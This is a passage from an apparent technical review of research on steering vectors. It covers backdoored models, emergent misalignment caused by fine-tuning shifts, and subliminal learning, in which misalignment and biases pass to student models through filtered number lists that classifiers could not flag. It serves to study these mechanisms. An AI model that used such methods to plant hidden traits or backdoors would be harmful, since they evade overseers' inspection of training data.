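On the backdoor task, Wang and colleagues added a single vector at the last token before every answer, and the model was nearly 100% accurate on new examples of the training task, even though choosing differently depending on whether the trigger is present seems to need more than a constant. The model couldn't report that it had a backdoor, but neither could the models with LoRA adapters, so that failure isn't specific to vectors.

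Attention could explain how this works. It turns the current token's activation into a query $q$ and each available token's activation into a key $k_j$. Token $j$ gets the score $q^\top k_j/\sqrt{d}$, where $d$ is the length of the list of numbers in a query, and its weight is proportional to the exponential of that score. If one adds $v$ to the current activation, the query changes by $W_Q v$ (leaving out the rescaling step), and each score changes by

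$$\frac{(W_Q v)^\top k_j}{\sqrt{d}}$$

The vector $v$ is the same for every prompt, but the keys differ. If $W_Q v$ lines up with the trigger's key, the last token attends more to the trigger when the prompt contains one, and little changes otherwise. For example, if the trigger and one other token have equal scores, each gets half the attention weight. Raising the trigger's score by 3 gives it 95%. If the information that attention copies from the trigger favours risk, the model then makes the risky choice.

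Wang and colleagues tested this by restoring the original model's queries at the last token. Doing so in every layer stopped the backdoor from working. They call this evidence preliminary, but it shows that the vector acts partly by changing what the last token attends to.

A steering vector is constant only at the layer where it is added. In *Small Vectors, Big Effects*, Sinii, Balagansky and colleagues (2025) trained a steering vector for one layer of Qwen2.5-Math-7B at a time and measured the shift it caused at each later layer. At the next layer, the shifts at different tokens had an average cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with their mean. The similarity fell at later layers, but stayed above 0.3 and rose again towards the end of the model. So even when a fine-tune shifts a late layer differently for every prompt, the cause could be a constant shift at an early layer.

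### Steering with the average shift

Fine-tuning on a narrow set of bad examples, such as code with security holes, can make a model give harmful answers on unrelated subjects, an effect called emergent misalignment. Cao and colleagues tested whether the fine-tuning shift alone can cause it. They fine-tuned six models on 6,000 insecure coding answers and averaged the shift over the coding requests. They then added three times this average to the original model at two to four layers, while it processed the prompt and for the next three generation steps.

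The test used the 313 harmful requests in the StrongREJECT benchmark. The table gives the percentage of answers that were both harmful and coherent.

| Model | Original | Fine-tuned | Original plus 3 × shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 0.0 | 11.5 | 18.2 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 0.3 | 13.4 | 19.8 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 0.0 | 19.8 | 23.3 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | 1.6 | 21.7 | 57.5 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 2.9 | 1.9 | 11.2 |
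| Llama 3.1 8B | 2.2 | 0.6 | 20.4 |

The steered model was more harmful than the fine-tuned one in all six cases, and again on a second benchmark. Cao and colleagues also found emergent misalignment with vectors from models fine-tuned on bad medical advice, risky financial advice and extreme sports. The rates are approximate, since another of their experiments gave a different rate for Qwen3.5-27B, 33.5%, in what appears to be the same setting.

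However, this compares a vector at triple strength with a weight update at normal strength. When Cao and colleagues varied the strength in Qwen3.5-27B, the unscaled shift produced one harmful answer out of 313, compared with 62 for the fine-tuned model. The rate rose to 8.6% at double strength and 37.4% at 2.5 times, then fell to 12.8% at triple strength and zero at five times, where only four answers were still coherent. They steered the first 16 layers in this experiment and layers 22 to 25 in the main one, so these results don't show what an unscaled shift would do in the middle layers. They support the claim that the vector's direction is enough to cause emergent misalignment, but not that a shift as large as the one fine-tuning produces is enough.

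The vector also doesn't reproduce everything the fine-tune does. On StrongREJECT, fine-tuning made Gemma and Llama slightly less harmful than the originals, but the vectors from those fine-tunes made them much more harmful. The fine-tuned models tended to put irrelevant code into their harmful answers. For Qwen3.5-27B, a judge scored this tendency at 40 out of 100 after fine-tuning and 11 with the vector.

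As a control, Cao and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3.5-27B on secure code and used the resulting shift in the same way. Adding this vector produced no harmful answers, so adding three times a fine-tuning shift doesn't always break the model's safeguards. However, they didn't give the two vectors equal lengths, which might explain part of the difference. The model fine-tuned on secure code gave harmful answers 9.9% of the time, so the average shift reproduced none of the fine-tune's effect in this case.

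A different constant vector might recover what the average shift misses. *RL Post-Training in Diffusion Transformers Is Activation Steering* (Meral, Oktay and colleagues, 2026) compared the average shift with a better choice of vector in diffusion transformers, which generate images and videos by starting from random noise and removing it over many steps. Other groups had used reinforcement learning to make these models write legible text in images, compose several objects correctly or produce pictures that people prefer. On six image models, adding the average shift to the original model recovered between 12% and 79% of the improvement.

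Meral and colleagues then kept the original weights frozen and trained vectors $s$ to minimise

$$\mathbb{E}\,\|f_s(x) - f_{\text{RL}}(x)\|^2$$

where $f_s$ is the steered model's prediction at one step and $f_{\text{RL}}$ is the tuned model's. The vectors were still the same for every prompt, but they now recovered between 90.0% and 96.3%. For legible text in Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, the share rose from 21.5% to 94.4%. (These are sets of vectors, with separate ones for each block and for early and late steps. This model needs 188 of them, which is still only 1.5% as many parameters as the LoRA adapter that Meral and colleagues compared them with.)

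The average shift minimises squared error in the activations, whereas training the vectors minimises error in the output, after later layers have processed those activations. For human preference, the average pointed in nearly the right direction but was too short. Lengthening it raised the gain from 0.95 to 1.23 points, compared with 1.42 for the trained vectors. A similar shortfall may explain why Cao and colleagues had to strengthen their shift. For legible text, the average pointed in the wrong direction. When Meral and colleagues removed the trained vectors' component along the average, 96% of the gain remained.

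Scores can overstate how closely the vectors match the tuned model. The vectors for legible text recovered 94% of the improvement in score, but closed only 69% of the mean squared gap between the two models' predictions. For human preference, the figures were 91% and 88%. Those vectors also reproduced the tuned model's side effects. Reinforcement learning had reduced the variety among images for the same prompt to 51.7% of the original level, and the vectors reduced it to 52.2%.

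### Removing the shift from the fine-tuned model

Meral and colleagues don't claim that the tuned models depend on such a shift. Testing this requires removing the shift, which Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) did in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* after finding that the shift appears even on text unrelated to the training.

Minder and colleagues studied 33 narrowly fine-tuned models, built from seven models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. Some had learned false facts from synthetic documents, for instance about how to bake a cake. Others had been trained on bad advice, on a guessing game with a secret word, or on number sequences that gave the model a preference for cats (an example of subliminal learning). They ran each fine-tuned model and its original on 10,000 samples of ordinary web text, and averaged the difference in middle-layer activations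 at each of the first five tokens.

Minder and colleagues inserted these average shifts into a prompt that gets the model to repeat a word, and recorded which tokens it predicted. On average, between 20% and 80% of the top 20 tokens were relevant to the training, depending on the type of fine-tune and the model. For the model fine-tuned to express a love of cats, they included "cat", "tiger" and "kitty". The researchers also added the shifts to the fine-tuned models as they generated text. With its shift added, a model trained on false baking facts responded to a request for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist with something like a cake recipe. This shows that the shift can amplify what the model learned, but because the model had already been fine-tuned, it doesn't show that the shift alone is enough to produce the behavior.

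An AI agent that had these results and could send five prompts to each pair of models identified the general subject of the training in 91% of cases. An agent that could only prompt the models did so in 39%, even with 50 prompts.

For the removal test, Minder and colleagues ran the fine-tuned and original models on the same text. Wherever the two differed along the average shift $\bar\delta$, they put back the original's value:

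$$\tilde h = P h_{\text{base}} + (I - P)h_{\text{ft}}, \qquad P = \frac{\bar\delta\,\bar\delta^\top}{\|\bar\delta\|^2}$$

For example, if $\bar\delta$ lies along the first axis, $h_{\text{base}} = (1, 2)$ and $h_{\text{ft}} = (4, 3)$, the result is $(1, 3)$.

This made three small models that had learned false facts through fine-tuning worse at predicting their training documents. Replacing activations along unrelated directions had much less effect. On ordinary web text, the Qwen and Llama models improved, which suggests that the shift was a form of overfitting. Gemma became slightly worse, but replacing activations along unrelated directions also made it worse.

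The test shows that the direction is needed to predict the training documents as well as the fine-tuned model does. It doesn't isolate the effect of the constant shift, because the replacement also removes any changes along $\bar\delta$ that vary from token to token. In the example, if the average shift were $(2, 0)$, subtracting only the constant would give $(2, 3)$ instead of $(1, 3)$. Minder and colleagues measured prediction error in this test, not whether the model still believed the false facts.

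Meral and colleagues also tested how these changes reach the output in Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, where image tokens attend to prompt tokens. When the image tokens attended to the prompt tokens, the researchers substituted the values the prompt tokens would have had in the original model, and left everything else unchanged. The trained vectors then kept only 20.5% of their gain for legible text and 10.5% for human preference, while the models tuned by reinforcement learning kept 26.4% and 24.5%. So the vectors and the weight updates both seem to work mainly by changing the information that image tokens get from the prompt.

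This route also explains how a constant can have a different effect on every picture. Let $m$ be the share of an image token's attention that goes to the prompt, and suppose that the key of every prompt token moves by the same $\delta$. The share then becomes $m'$, with

$$\frac{m'}{1-m'} = \frac{m}{1-m}\,e^{q^\top\delta/\sqrt d}$$

An image token that put 20% of its attention on the prompt might now put 40% there if $q^\top\delta/\sqrt d$ is 1, or 8% if it is −1. The change depends on the token's query, which depends on the picture.

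### Training a vector in place of the weights

In their bias-only experiments, Sinii and colleagues trained one vector per layer by reinforcement learning on maths problems. The experiments covered four models, two training sets and two tests. The vectors matched or beat full training in six of the 16 combinations and fell short by 1 to 7 percentage points in the other ten. LoRA closed the gap completely in two of those ten, narrowed it in seven and slightly widened it in one, so their table doesn't support their claim that LoRA always closes the remaining gap.

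Changes that depend on the input are needed most consistently in Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, which already specialises in maths. In this model, the vectors recovered 88–89% of the improvement from full training in all four combinations, and LoRA recovered 96–99%.

Vakada, Li and Ji (2026), in *Label-Free Steering*, also trained one vector per layer by reinforcement learning, but without using the correct answers. The model answered each question several times, and training rewarded the answers that matched the most common one. The table compares the vectors' accuracy (in per cent) with that of full training and of a LoRA adapter with the same number of parameters, about 100,000.

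| Model and test | Original | Vectors | LoRA, same size | Full training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, maths | 45.9 | 76.7 | 69.3 | 77.0 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, maths | 56.0 | 79.5 | 78.8 | 83.8 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B, diagrams | 73.6 | 78.3 | 75.3 | 80.2 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B, visual logic | 37.5 | 43.4 | 35.9 | 46.1 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B, visual maths | 61.6 | 65.4 | 63.8 | 62.6 |

The vectors recovered 99% of the improvement in the first row but only 68–71% on diagrams and visual logic. They beat the LoRA adapter of the same size every time, so with so few parameters, LoRA's ability to respond to the input didn't make up for its other limitations. Vakada and colleagues trained on the test questions themselves, which is how the method is meant to be used. But the maths vectors also raised accuracy on 4,500 other problems, by 24.6 points for Qwen2.5-7B, to 70.9%, and by 22.9 points for the maths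 model, to 75.4%.

Some of the gain a constant vector produces in maths comes from changing the first word of the answer, so the gain doesn't show that reasoning itself is a constant shift. In *Small Vectors, Big Effects*, Sinii and colleagues trained a vector for only the last layer of Qwen2.5-Math-7B. It closed over half the gap to full training, mostly by making the model more likely to begin its answer with "To". When they added "To" to the end of each prompt without changing the model, accuracy rose by 10–11 points, about three-quarters of the vector's gain. In Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, the last-layer vector made "Step" more likely and closed only a modest part of the gap.

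A vector at a single layer didn't match vectors at all layers when the models sampled their answers at random, though several single-layer vectors did when the model always chose the most probable token. Sinii and colleagues therefore think one vector can reach the right mechanism but can't make the model confident enough in its choices.

Rank-1 adapters are the next step up from a vector, because they write in a fixed direction but vary the strength. In *Rank-1 LoRAs Encode Interpretable Reasoning Signals*, Ward, Riechers and Shai (2025) trained one adapter for each of seven matrices in every layer of Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, using 1,000 worked solutions from DeepSeek R1, a model that reasons at length before it answers. The 448 adapters had less than 0.03% as many parameters as the model, and they recovered 73% of full fine-tuning's improvement on the AIME 2024 maths competition, 86% on MATH-500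 and 90% on a test of graduate-level science.

When Ward and colleagues tried steering with the adapters' directions, the results were inconclusive. They needed more than 50 times the normal magnitude to get a noticeable effect, and the model then kept backtracking and writing "Wait". The problem may be timing, since some of the adapters respond to specific things, such as single-letter variables or the word "Wait", while a constant vector would apply the same push everywhere. But they took their directions from the adapters and didn't train constant vectors to replace them, so better vectors might still work.

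The strongest result for steering vectors trained from scratch comes from image generation. Meral and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train only the steering vectors of Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, starting from zero. The vectors achieved 104.6% of the weight update's gain for legible text and 103.6% for human preference. 25 people compared the pictures with those from the tuned models and showed no clear preference. The vectors contained no information about the words a user had asked for, so that information must have come from the frozen model.

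### Narrow data and existing abilities

Narrow training data makes a constant shift more likely, and a short calculation shows why. Take a layer with output $Wx_t + b$ at token $t$, and let $g_t$ be the gradient of the loss at that output. The gradients for the bias and the weights are

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial b} = \sum_t g_t, \qquad \frac{\partial L}{\partial W} = \sum_t g_t x_t^\top$$

If the examples all need a similar shift, the $g_t$ add up and training pushes the bias strongly. If they need different shifts, the $g_t$ can cancel. For example, suppose $g_1 = (1, 0)$ for the input $(1, 0)$ and $g_2 = (-1, 0)$ for the input $(0, 1)$. The bias gradient is zero, but the weight gradient isn't, because the weights can treat the two inputs differently.

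Vakada and colleagues prove that the guaranteed improvement from one small training step is proportional to the squared length of the part of the gradient that the trainable parameters can reach. They trained vectors at nine layers, one at a time and with the same number of parameters each. The rank correlation between this squared length and how well training worked was 0.92.

Minder and colleagues tested the effect of narrow data by mixing ordinary web text into 40,000 documents about false facts. Adding even 4,000 web samples substantially weakened the readable traces. With 40,000, their agent could no longer reliably identify the fine-tuning subject in any of the models. If a model could learn only a constant shift, and ordinary text required none, the best compromise after adding 4,000 samples would still be 91% of the original shift. The much larger drop suggests that the models learned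 to distinguish the false-fact documents from other text. Minder and colleagues looked for traces on unrelated text, so the shift may still be present when a model reads about a subject from those documents, such as cakes. Part of the drop may also reflect weaker learning, because Llama in particular absorbed the false facts less well from mixed data.

Ordinary chat training, which uses very varied data, left little or no readable trace. Minder and colleagues warn that narrowly fine-tuned models may be poor stand-ins for models that acquired a behaviour through broad training. The same caution applies to Cao and colleagues' constant vectors, which all came from narrow fine-tunes.

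But a constant vector can fall short on narrow data and work well on varied prompts. DreamBooth, which teaches an image model a new subject, uses extremely narrow data. Meral and colleagues used it to teach FLUX.1-dev six fictional people from ten pictures each, then trained constant vectors to imitate the result. The vectors recovered 68–83% of the improvement in likeness, compared with 81–91% for a LoRA adapter of the same size. For a toy cat, they reproduced the general appearance but not the painted face. Constant vectors recovered nearly all of the improvement in text legibility, even though the prompts for that task asked for many different phrases.

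The model's existing abilities seem to matter more. The fictional people were new to the model, whereas it could already handle, though unreliably, the image-composition prompts that Meral and colleagues studied. The original model had failed on these prompts three times out of three but still succeeded on 14.9% of fourth attempts. Constant vectors recovered 97.7% of the improvement from reinforcement learning on these prompts.

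The training method also differs between these cases, since DreamBooth is supervised. But supervision can't be the whole explanation, because Wang and colleagues' fine-tunes were also supervised and constant vectors could replace them. A vector could make "City 12345" behave like London because Gemma already contained a great deal of information about London. A model has no such information to activate for a person who doesn't exist, so the weight update has to supply some.

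## Training a model to imitate a steered model

The last two sections started with a fine-tune and looked for a vector to replace it. Researchers can also go from a vector to a weight update, by training a model to imitate a steered one. Blank and colleagues call this steering vector distillation. (Distillation is the usual name for training one model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher.)

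1. Add a steering vector to a model and have this teacher answer many prompts.
2. Fine-tune the student, a fresh copy of the original model, on the prompts and answers, without adding the vector.
3. Compare the student's fine-tuning shift with the teacher's vector.

If the vector makes the teacher answer questions like a pirate, the student predictably learns to do the same. But a student can also acquire a trait from answers with no apparent connection to it, such as lists of numbers.

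### Subliminal learning

In *Subliminal Learning*, Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025) told a teacher model to love owls and had it continue lists of numbers. They discarded any answer that didn't fit a strict number format and fine-tuned a student, a fresh copy of the same model, on the rest. The student's preference for owls rose substantially. The effect also appeared with other animals and with trees, and when the teacher wrote code or step-by-step solutions to maths problems. When the teacher was misaligned, the student became misaligned too, even after the researchers removed numbers with bad associations, such as 666. Neither the researchers nor the language models they used as classifiers could reliably find the traits in the data.

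Subliminal learning usually fails if the teacher and student start from different models. Numbers from GPT-4.1 nano passed a trait to another copy of GPT-4.1 nano but not to Qwen2.5. Traits did pass between GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o, probably because OpenAI trained both from the same checkpoint.

Cloud and colleagues prove that one small enough step of gradient descent on any of the teacher's outputs moves the student towards the teacher, if both started from the same weights. The argument is short when the student minimises squared error. Let the teacher's weights differ from the student's by a small update $\tau$, and let $J$ be the matrix of derivatives of the model's output with respect to its weights. The two outputs then differ by about $J\tau$, so the student's step is $\eta J^\top J\tau$, where $\eta$ is the learning rate, and

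$$\tau \cdot (\eta J^\top J \tau) = \eta\,\|J\tau\|^2 \ge 0$$

The step therefore never points away from the teacher, whatever the input. This would not be guaranteed if the student had started from other weights, because its $J$ would be different.

However, this doesn't cover the owl experiment. A teacher given a system prompt to love owls has the same weights as the student, so $\tau$ is zero.

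### Treating the prompt as a vector

Blank and colleagues fill this gap by treating the system prompt as an approximate steering vector. As training proceeds, they track

$$\cos(v_{\text{prompt}}, \Delta h_n)$$

averaged over layers, where $v_{\text{prompt}}$ is the prompt shift defined in the first section and $\Delta h_n$ is the student's fine-tuning shift after $n$ steps. They measure both at the marker that opens the model's turn.

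The students were rank-8 LoRA versions of Qwen2.5 7B and Gemma 3 4B, trained on 10,000 number lists per trait. The lists went through a strict filter. For the cat data, a second model looked for any list that might allude to cats, such as one containing 9 (nine lives) or 99 97 116 ("cat" in ASCII).

For every trait, the cosine rose steadily over the first 1,000 training steps, while it stayed near 0.1 for students trained on numbers from a neutrally prompted teacher. All the shifts come from number prompts, so they share a component regardless of trait. After Blank and colleagues subtracted the average over traits, each student's shift still had a high cosine with its own teacher's prompt shift and typically a cosine near zero with the other teachers' shifts.

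They then tested whether the two shifts cause the behaviour.

| Shift | Intervention | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Student's | Add it to the original model | The trait appears |
| Student's | Put the original model's component along it back into the student | Over half of the trait's effect disappears |
| Teacher's | Steer the teacher with it, with no trait in the prompt, and train a student on the numbers | The student acquires the trait |
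| Teacher's | Remove it from the prompted teacher while it writes the numbers | The student acquires almost none of the trait |

The evidence is stronger for the teacher's shift than for the student's. In Qwen, adding the student's shift didn't reproduce the whole effect of fine-tuning, and replacing it didn't remove the whole effect, so Blank and colleagues don't claim a complete explanation. They also tuned the "single vector" to work well, choosing the layer and strength separately for each test. In Qwen, they took the student's shift from layer 10 and added it at every layer at 0.6 times its size, but added the teacher's shift at layer 23 at three times its size.

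Most of the prompt's effect on the numbers seems to have little to do with cats. Adding half the prompt shift in every block lowered the original model's average loss on the teacher's number lists from 0.727 to 0.682 per token, which is 32% of the reduction from putting the cat prompt in front of the lists. But removing the prompt shift from the teacher stopped nearly all of the preference's transfer, so the prompt's other effects can't have contributed much to it.

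The account also holds when the teacher's trait comes from its weights. Blank and colleagues fine-tuned a teacher on 400 questions and answers expressing a love of cats. Its student named cats in 19.2% of answers. Steering the original model with the student's shift produced 58% of the preference, and removing the shift from the student eliminated over 80% of it.

### Traits that transfer and traits that don't

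For 16 animals, Blank and colleagues measured how often the prompt shift steered the original model into naming the animal as its favourite, and how often a student named it after training on number lists. In Qwen2.5 7B the two rates were correlated ($\rho = 0.752$). Steering never worked for raccoons, rabbits, giraffes or frogs, and none of these preferences transferred. Peacocks were an exception, because steering worked well but the student showed no preference for them after two passes through the data and needed ten. Steering success also predicted transfer in Llama 3.1 8B and OLMo 3 7B.

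Blank and colleagues conclude that students don't learn prompts that a steering vector approximates badly. That is plausible, but some animals may be hard to make a model prefer by any method, which would lower both rates.

Their experiment with random vectors shows that a student can learn its teacher's vector without picking up a visible trait. This time they steered the teachers directly while the teachers wrote number lists. Some vectors were random, and others were picked at random from a sparse autoencoder, a network that splits activations into many candidate features. Five vectors had a clear effect on ordinary text, such as making it concise or Shakespearean, and two, for baby talk and Gen Z slang, had a weak one. Within 1,000 steps, every student's shift had a cosine above 0.5 with its teacher's vector, but only students of the five strong vectors changed noticeably in their ordinary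 answers.

Transfer between different models was weak or absent. Training on number lists from a Qwen2.5 7B model that favored cats raised the share of answers naming cats from 2.0% to 67.7% in another copy of the same model. In four other sizes of Qwen2.5, training on the same lists changed the share by between −3.7 and +0.7 percentage points. Training OLMo 3 7B on lists from Qwen2.5 7B, or the reverse, raised the share for cats, dogs or tigers by at most 1.3 points.

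Blank and colleagues think that a vector has some effects that any model would share, such as more talk of cats, and others that depend on the particular model, such as slightly different digits. Filtering removes the first kind and leaves the second. This fits with the finding that filtering ordinary prose can't remove everything that models share. *Subliminal Learning Across Models* reports, with some caveats, that normal-looking text can transfer a positive view of, for example, New York City or Ronald Reagan between model families.

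### How number lists can teach a direction

A first-order approximation shows why training on a steered teacher's tokens should push the student along the teacher's vector. Suppose the teacher adds a small vector $v$ to an activation. Let $J$ now stand for the derivatives of the logits (the scores that the model turns into next-token probabilities) with respect to that activation, so the logits change by about $Jv$. Let $p$ be the original model's probabilities and $p_T$ the teacher's. On average over the teacher's tokens, gradient descent pushes the student's activation in the direction $J^\top(p_T - p)$. The component of this push along $v$ is proportional to

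$$v^\top J^\top (p_T - p) \approx \text{Var}_p(Jv)$$

The right-hand side is the variance of the changes in the logits, with each token weighted by its probability. A variance can't be negative, so the average push never points against $v$. The formula doesn't depend on what $v$ means, which is consistent with the results for random vectors. $J$ is specific to the model, so the guarantee doesn't extend to a student with different weights.

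For example, suppose two digits have a probability of 0.5 each and the vector raises the first digit's logit by 0.2. The variance is $0.5 \times 0.5 \times 0.2^2 = 0.01$. If the first digit had a probability of 0.99, the variance would be only about 0.0004. So the signal comes mainly from places where the model could easily have written something else.

Blank and colleagues looked for this push in real gradients. They averaged over 1,024 prompts and found that, compared with the gradients on neutral numbers, those on cat-prompted numbers had a small but consistent component along the prompt shift.

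The calculation also helps relate their account to earlier ones. Schrodi and colleagues (2025) traced subliminal learning to *divergence tokens*, the rare positions where teachers with different traits would write different tokens. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) recount in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* that masking those positions during training eliminates the effect. Both accounts can be right, because divergence tokens locate the signal in the data and steering vector distillation describes what the student learns from it.

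Zur and colleagues (2025) had proposed *token entanglement*. A model computes the logit of token $i$ as $u_i \cdot h$, where $h$ is the final activation and $u_i$ is that token's vector. Adding a small multiple of the "owl" vector to $h$ changes the logit of "owl" and of every other token whose vector isn't at right angles to the "owl" vector. A model has far more tokens than dimensions, so some overlap is unavoidable, and a token like "087" may become more probable along with "owl". Training on "087" might then make "owl" more probable. A direction could affect the numbers a model generates in this way, but this can't be the only way, because Schrodi and colleagues found that subliminal learning persisted without the entangled tokens. Blank and colleagues add that a student of a cat-loving teacher never names the cat as its *least* favourite animal, which a general boost to the word "cat"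 wouldn't explain.

*Subliminal Learning as a Byproduct of Superposition* (2025) looks for the overlap inside the network instead. In superposition, a model stores more features than it has dimensions, so features for numbers and for liking an animal can overlap. In two toy models, suppressing superposition also suppressed subliminal learning. The evidence from a language model was weaker, since the features activated by subliminal numbers were related to animals no more often than those activated by control numbers.

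Aden-Ali and colleagues (2026) give a more general account, which doesn't need the teacher to write anything. They start with an existing set of preference data, where each prompt $x$ has a preferred answer $y^+$ and a rejected answer $y^-$. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) gives their score for each pair as

$$w = \left[\log\frac{p(y^+\mid x, s^*)}{p(y^-\mid x, s^*)}\right] - \left[\log\frac{p(y^+\mid x)}{p(y^-\mid x)}\right]$$

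where $s^*$ is a system prompt that asks for the trait. The score is high if that prompt would make the model favour the preferred answer more strongly. One keeps the highest-scoring pairs, after adjusting for length, and trains a student to prefer $y^+$ to $y^-$ without the system prompt. The student acquires the trait, although no single pair need mention it.

The explanation rests on log-linearity, the assumption that a log-probability is close to a dot product, $\log p(y \mid x, s) \approx \psi(s)\cdot\varphi(x, y)$. Writing $\psi_0$ for the value of $\psi$ without a system prompt, we get

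$$w \approx \big(\psi(s^*) - \psi_0\big)\cdot\big(\varphi(x, y^+) - \varphi(x, y^-)\big)$$

The system prompt then acts through one fixed vector, $\psi(s^*) - \psi_0$, and selection keeps the pairs that align with it. This vector resembles a steering vector, but it comes from a description of the model's probabilities rather than from its residual stream. Unlike the effect with number lists, this effect transfers to different student models, perhaps because different models score ordinary answers similarly.

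### Adam, SGD and the rank of the update

Training still has to turn a push on the activations into a change in the weights. Plain stochastic gradient descent (SGD) moves each weight in proportion to its gradient. Adam, the usual choice for language models, also divides each gradient by a running estimate of its typical size.

Suppose one weight's gradient alternates between 10 and −10, while another's is always 0.01. With a learning rate of 0.001, 100 steps of SGD move the second weight by only 0.001, and a much higher rate would make the first weight swing back and forth by large amounts. If we ignore Adam's averaging of past gradients, it moves each weight by about 0.001 per step, so the second weight travels 0.1 while the first goes back and forth. A weak but consistent signal is therefore more likely to change the weights noticeably under Adam than under SGD.

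Blank and colleagues produced the cat preference with Adam but not with plain SGD, even when they adjusted the learning rates to give similar final losses. They traced the failure to a small share of the LoRA weights that had very large gradients. When they froze the 10% of weights with the largest gradients and gave the rest a common scale, the preference transferred without further adaptive scaling. They say they have no principled explanation of why this scaling is necessary.

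Adam seems to make the transfer much easier to obtain, but it may not be strictly necessary. In concurrent work, Nief and colleagues found that SGD and another optimiser, Muon, worked about as well as Adam. Blank and colleagues could not replicate the SGD result with the same settings. Morgulis and Hewitt (2026), in *Subliminal Steering*, also got SGD to work in four models, but only after an extensive search for learning rates. For Qwen2.5 7B they needed a rate of 0.3, 1,500 times the rate they used with Adam. Their teachers were steered rather than prompted, which gives a stronger signal.

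The evidence on full fine-tuning has changed similarly. Blank and colleagues found no subliminal learning in three models when they trained all the weights. When they steered the teacher directly, full fine-tuning installed the vector, but less consistently, with cosines above 0.3 instead of 0.5. Nief and colleagues found that the effect rises and then falls with LoRA rank. Qwen's preference for cats rose from 9.5% before training to 39.0% at rank 8, but fell to 1.4% at rank 128. They called subliminal learning an artifact of LoRA, and suggested that a less restricted update may be able to match the teacher's digits without picking up the trait.

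But Nief and colleagues compared ranks with mostly fixed training settings. *Subliminal learning happens at every rank, given the right learning rate and enough data* (Feng, 2026) tuned the learning rate and the amount of data, and found the effect at every rank and under full fine-tuning. Morgulis and Hewitt also report transfer under full fine-tuning with steered teachers. So a low rank, like Adam, seems to be helpful but not necessary.

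### Where the student's update acts

A fine-tuning shift that looks constant across questions can come from an update that acts on only a few tokens. Nief and colleagues trained Qwen students with the model's default system prompt, which begins by identifying it as Qwen. At rank 8, the cat student named cats in 39.0% of answers with that prompt, but in only 2.6% with an empty prompt and 1.0% with a prompt identifying it as ChatGPT.

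They then switched the adapter on and off at individual tokens. Leaving it on only at the word "Qwen" preserved most of the effect, and leaving it on everywhere except there removed most of it. The MLPs in the first half of the model accounted for most of the effect. Copying their outputs into a model without the adapter brought out the preference at many positions in the prompt, but not at the last token before the answer, so attention must still process what the MLPs add.

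At ranks below 64, the strongest rank-1 part of the adapter alone produced most of the effect. Its strength seems to depend on tokens that appeared in every training example. This can be reconciled with Blank and colleagues' results because they measure the student with the same neutral system prompt before every question. An update that acts on that prompt could produce much the same shift each time.

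Amjith, Hamidieh and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities*, tested a constant vector more directly, in a model that processes images as well as text. Their students trained only on numbers, but their representations of unrelated images moved towards those of pictures of the trait. For animals and colours, the average movement was 5.4% of the distance between pictures of the trait and pictures of similar things. The researchers averaged each student's shift over text tokens and added it to every token of the original model, including image tokens. This moved the image representations 2.11 times as far as the student's own weights did. The vector was therefore enough to move them towards the trait, but it moved them too far, partly because fine-tuning had changed the text tokens more than the image tokens.

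When these models supplied the text input to an image generator, the constant vector raised the share of pictures showing cats by 7.2 percentage points, and the students raised it by 5.3. Students that had learned a colour hardly changed the pictures. Making a dress crimson required a large shift at the word "dress", and spreading the shift over all the words produced little of the colour.

Much of what a student learns from its teacher seems to be the concept rather than the teacher's attitude to it. Amjith and colleagues trained students to imitate teachers that hated cats, and these students named a cat as an animal they love in 39% of answers, compared with 42% for students of cat-loving teachers and 8% for the original model. But the attitude did matter for crimson, which students named as their favourite colour 65% of the time if the teacher loved it and 3% if the teacher hated it.

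They also found that the weight update identifies the trait better than the average shift does. For a candidate word with direction $\hat\tau$ (its average activation minus the average for other words, scaled to length 1), they compute

$$\sum_m \|\hat\tau^\top \Delta W_m\|^2$$

over the matrices $m$ that write to the residual stream. This measures how strongly the update can write along that word's direction, over all possible inputs. Among 12,688 English words, the true trait came first for 24 of 30 students and in the top ten for all of them. The misses were close, such as "kitten" for cat. When the researchers instead compared the average shift with the same word directions, the trait never reached the top ten, because general words such as "awesome" scored higher. Comparing each student with the others raised this to 26 of 30. The average shift therefore contains the trait, mixed with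 changes that many students share.

### Complex biases and recovered vectors

Prompting a teacher does not reliably produce subliminal learning. It worked in only one of four models in Morgulis and Hewitt's experiments. They replaced the prompt with a vector trained by gradient descent to make the model produce a target phrase. While the teacher wrote numbers, they added the vector at nearly every layer and every token, using the largest strength at which the teacher could still do the task.

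Animal preferences transferred more strongly with steered teachers in all four models. So did eight *complex biases*, which are whole statements such as "AI is superior to humans" and "Barack Obama is the CEO of Apple". Training raised the probability that the students gave these statements, but it stayed so low that they would seldom write them unprompted.

The student's shift followed the teacher's vector closely. When Morgulis and Hewitt steered later layers of the teacher, the best alignment in the student also moved to later layers. When they subtracted the vector instead of adding it, the student's shift generally reversed. The alignment appeared with questions about animals, number prompts and everyday questions such as how to defrost a freezer.

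They also tried to recover the vector from the teacher's number lists by freezing the original model and training a single vector, along with its strength and range of layers, to predict those lists. In Qwen, the recovered vectors had an average cosine of 0.67 with the originals for animals and 0.63 for the complex biases; in DeepSeek 7B, the averages were 0.75 and 0.73. The cosine varied widely by topic. In Qwen, it was 0.97 for "AI is superior to humans" but 0.16 for a statement that everything is hopeless and the world is going to end. Adding a recovered vector to the original model often made it repeat the target statement, even though the number lists had never contained it.

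This recovery failed on data from prompted teachers. Hadley and Gultepe (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation*, also report that students of steered teachers imitate the steering vector but students of prompted teachers do not. Both findings are hard to reconcile with Blank and colleagues' claim that prompted students learn the prompt shift. The results may differ because Morgulis and Hewitt look for one vector that works at equal strength across a band of layers, while Blank and colleagues compute a separate prompt shift for each layer. If a prompt shifts activations in different directions at different layers, the per-layer method could detect that students learned the shift, while a search for a single vector could miss it.

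### Distilling a vector on purpose

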